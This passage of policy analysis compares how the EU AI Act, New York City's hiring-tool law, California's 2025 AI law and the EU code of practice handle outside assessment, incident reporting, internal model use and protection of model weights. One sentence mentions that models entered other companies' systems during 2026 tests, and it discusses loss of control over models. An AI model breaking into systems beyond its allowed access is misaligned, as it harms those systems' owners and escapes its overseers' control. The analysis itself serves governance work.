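The AI Act classes both the triage tool and a tool that ranks emergency calls for a fire brigade as high-risk, and a wrong ranking by either can kill. A notified body will usually assess the triage tool because it is a medical device, but the fire brigade tool's provider can do the whole assessment itself. The scrutiny differs because regulators built a system of outside assessors for medical devices long before AI and never built one for dispatch software.

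New York City's law on hiring tools is easy to avoid, but it requires someone independent to calculate how a tool treats men and women. The EU's AI Act will require far more evidence from the same vendor but no outside assessor. An authority may ask for the vendor's file later, most likely after a rejected applicant complains, but applicants seldom know why a tool rejected them. Requiring assessment by a notified body for every use the Act lists as high-risk would overwhelm the few qualified assessors. The EU could first require it for uses where an error can kill, such as emergency dispatch, and have authorities check a random sample of files for the other uses.

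Incidents can also fall outside the duty to report. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when models entered other companies' systems during the 2026 tests, so most of those cases would probably not have qualified even with a lower computing threshold. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, the developer would have no duty under that definition to tell the state until somebody was injured. The EU's code is better because it treats the theft of weights as a serious incident whether or not anyone is hurt.

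The code applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Anthropic considers internal use the more likely source of catastrophic harm from misalignment. California's law covers internal use, but state officials receive the developer's own summaries, and the law gives outside assessors no right to see the underlying evidence.

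No regime requires developers to protect model weights against state-backed attackers. The EU's code requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. California requires companies to describe their security practices. A developer could meet both duties with defences at about RAND's SL3, and say so openly, even though a foreign government might want to steal its model.
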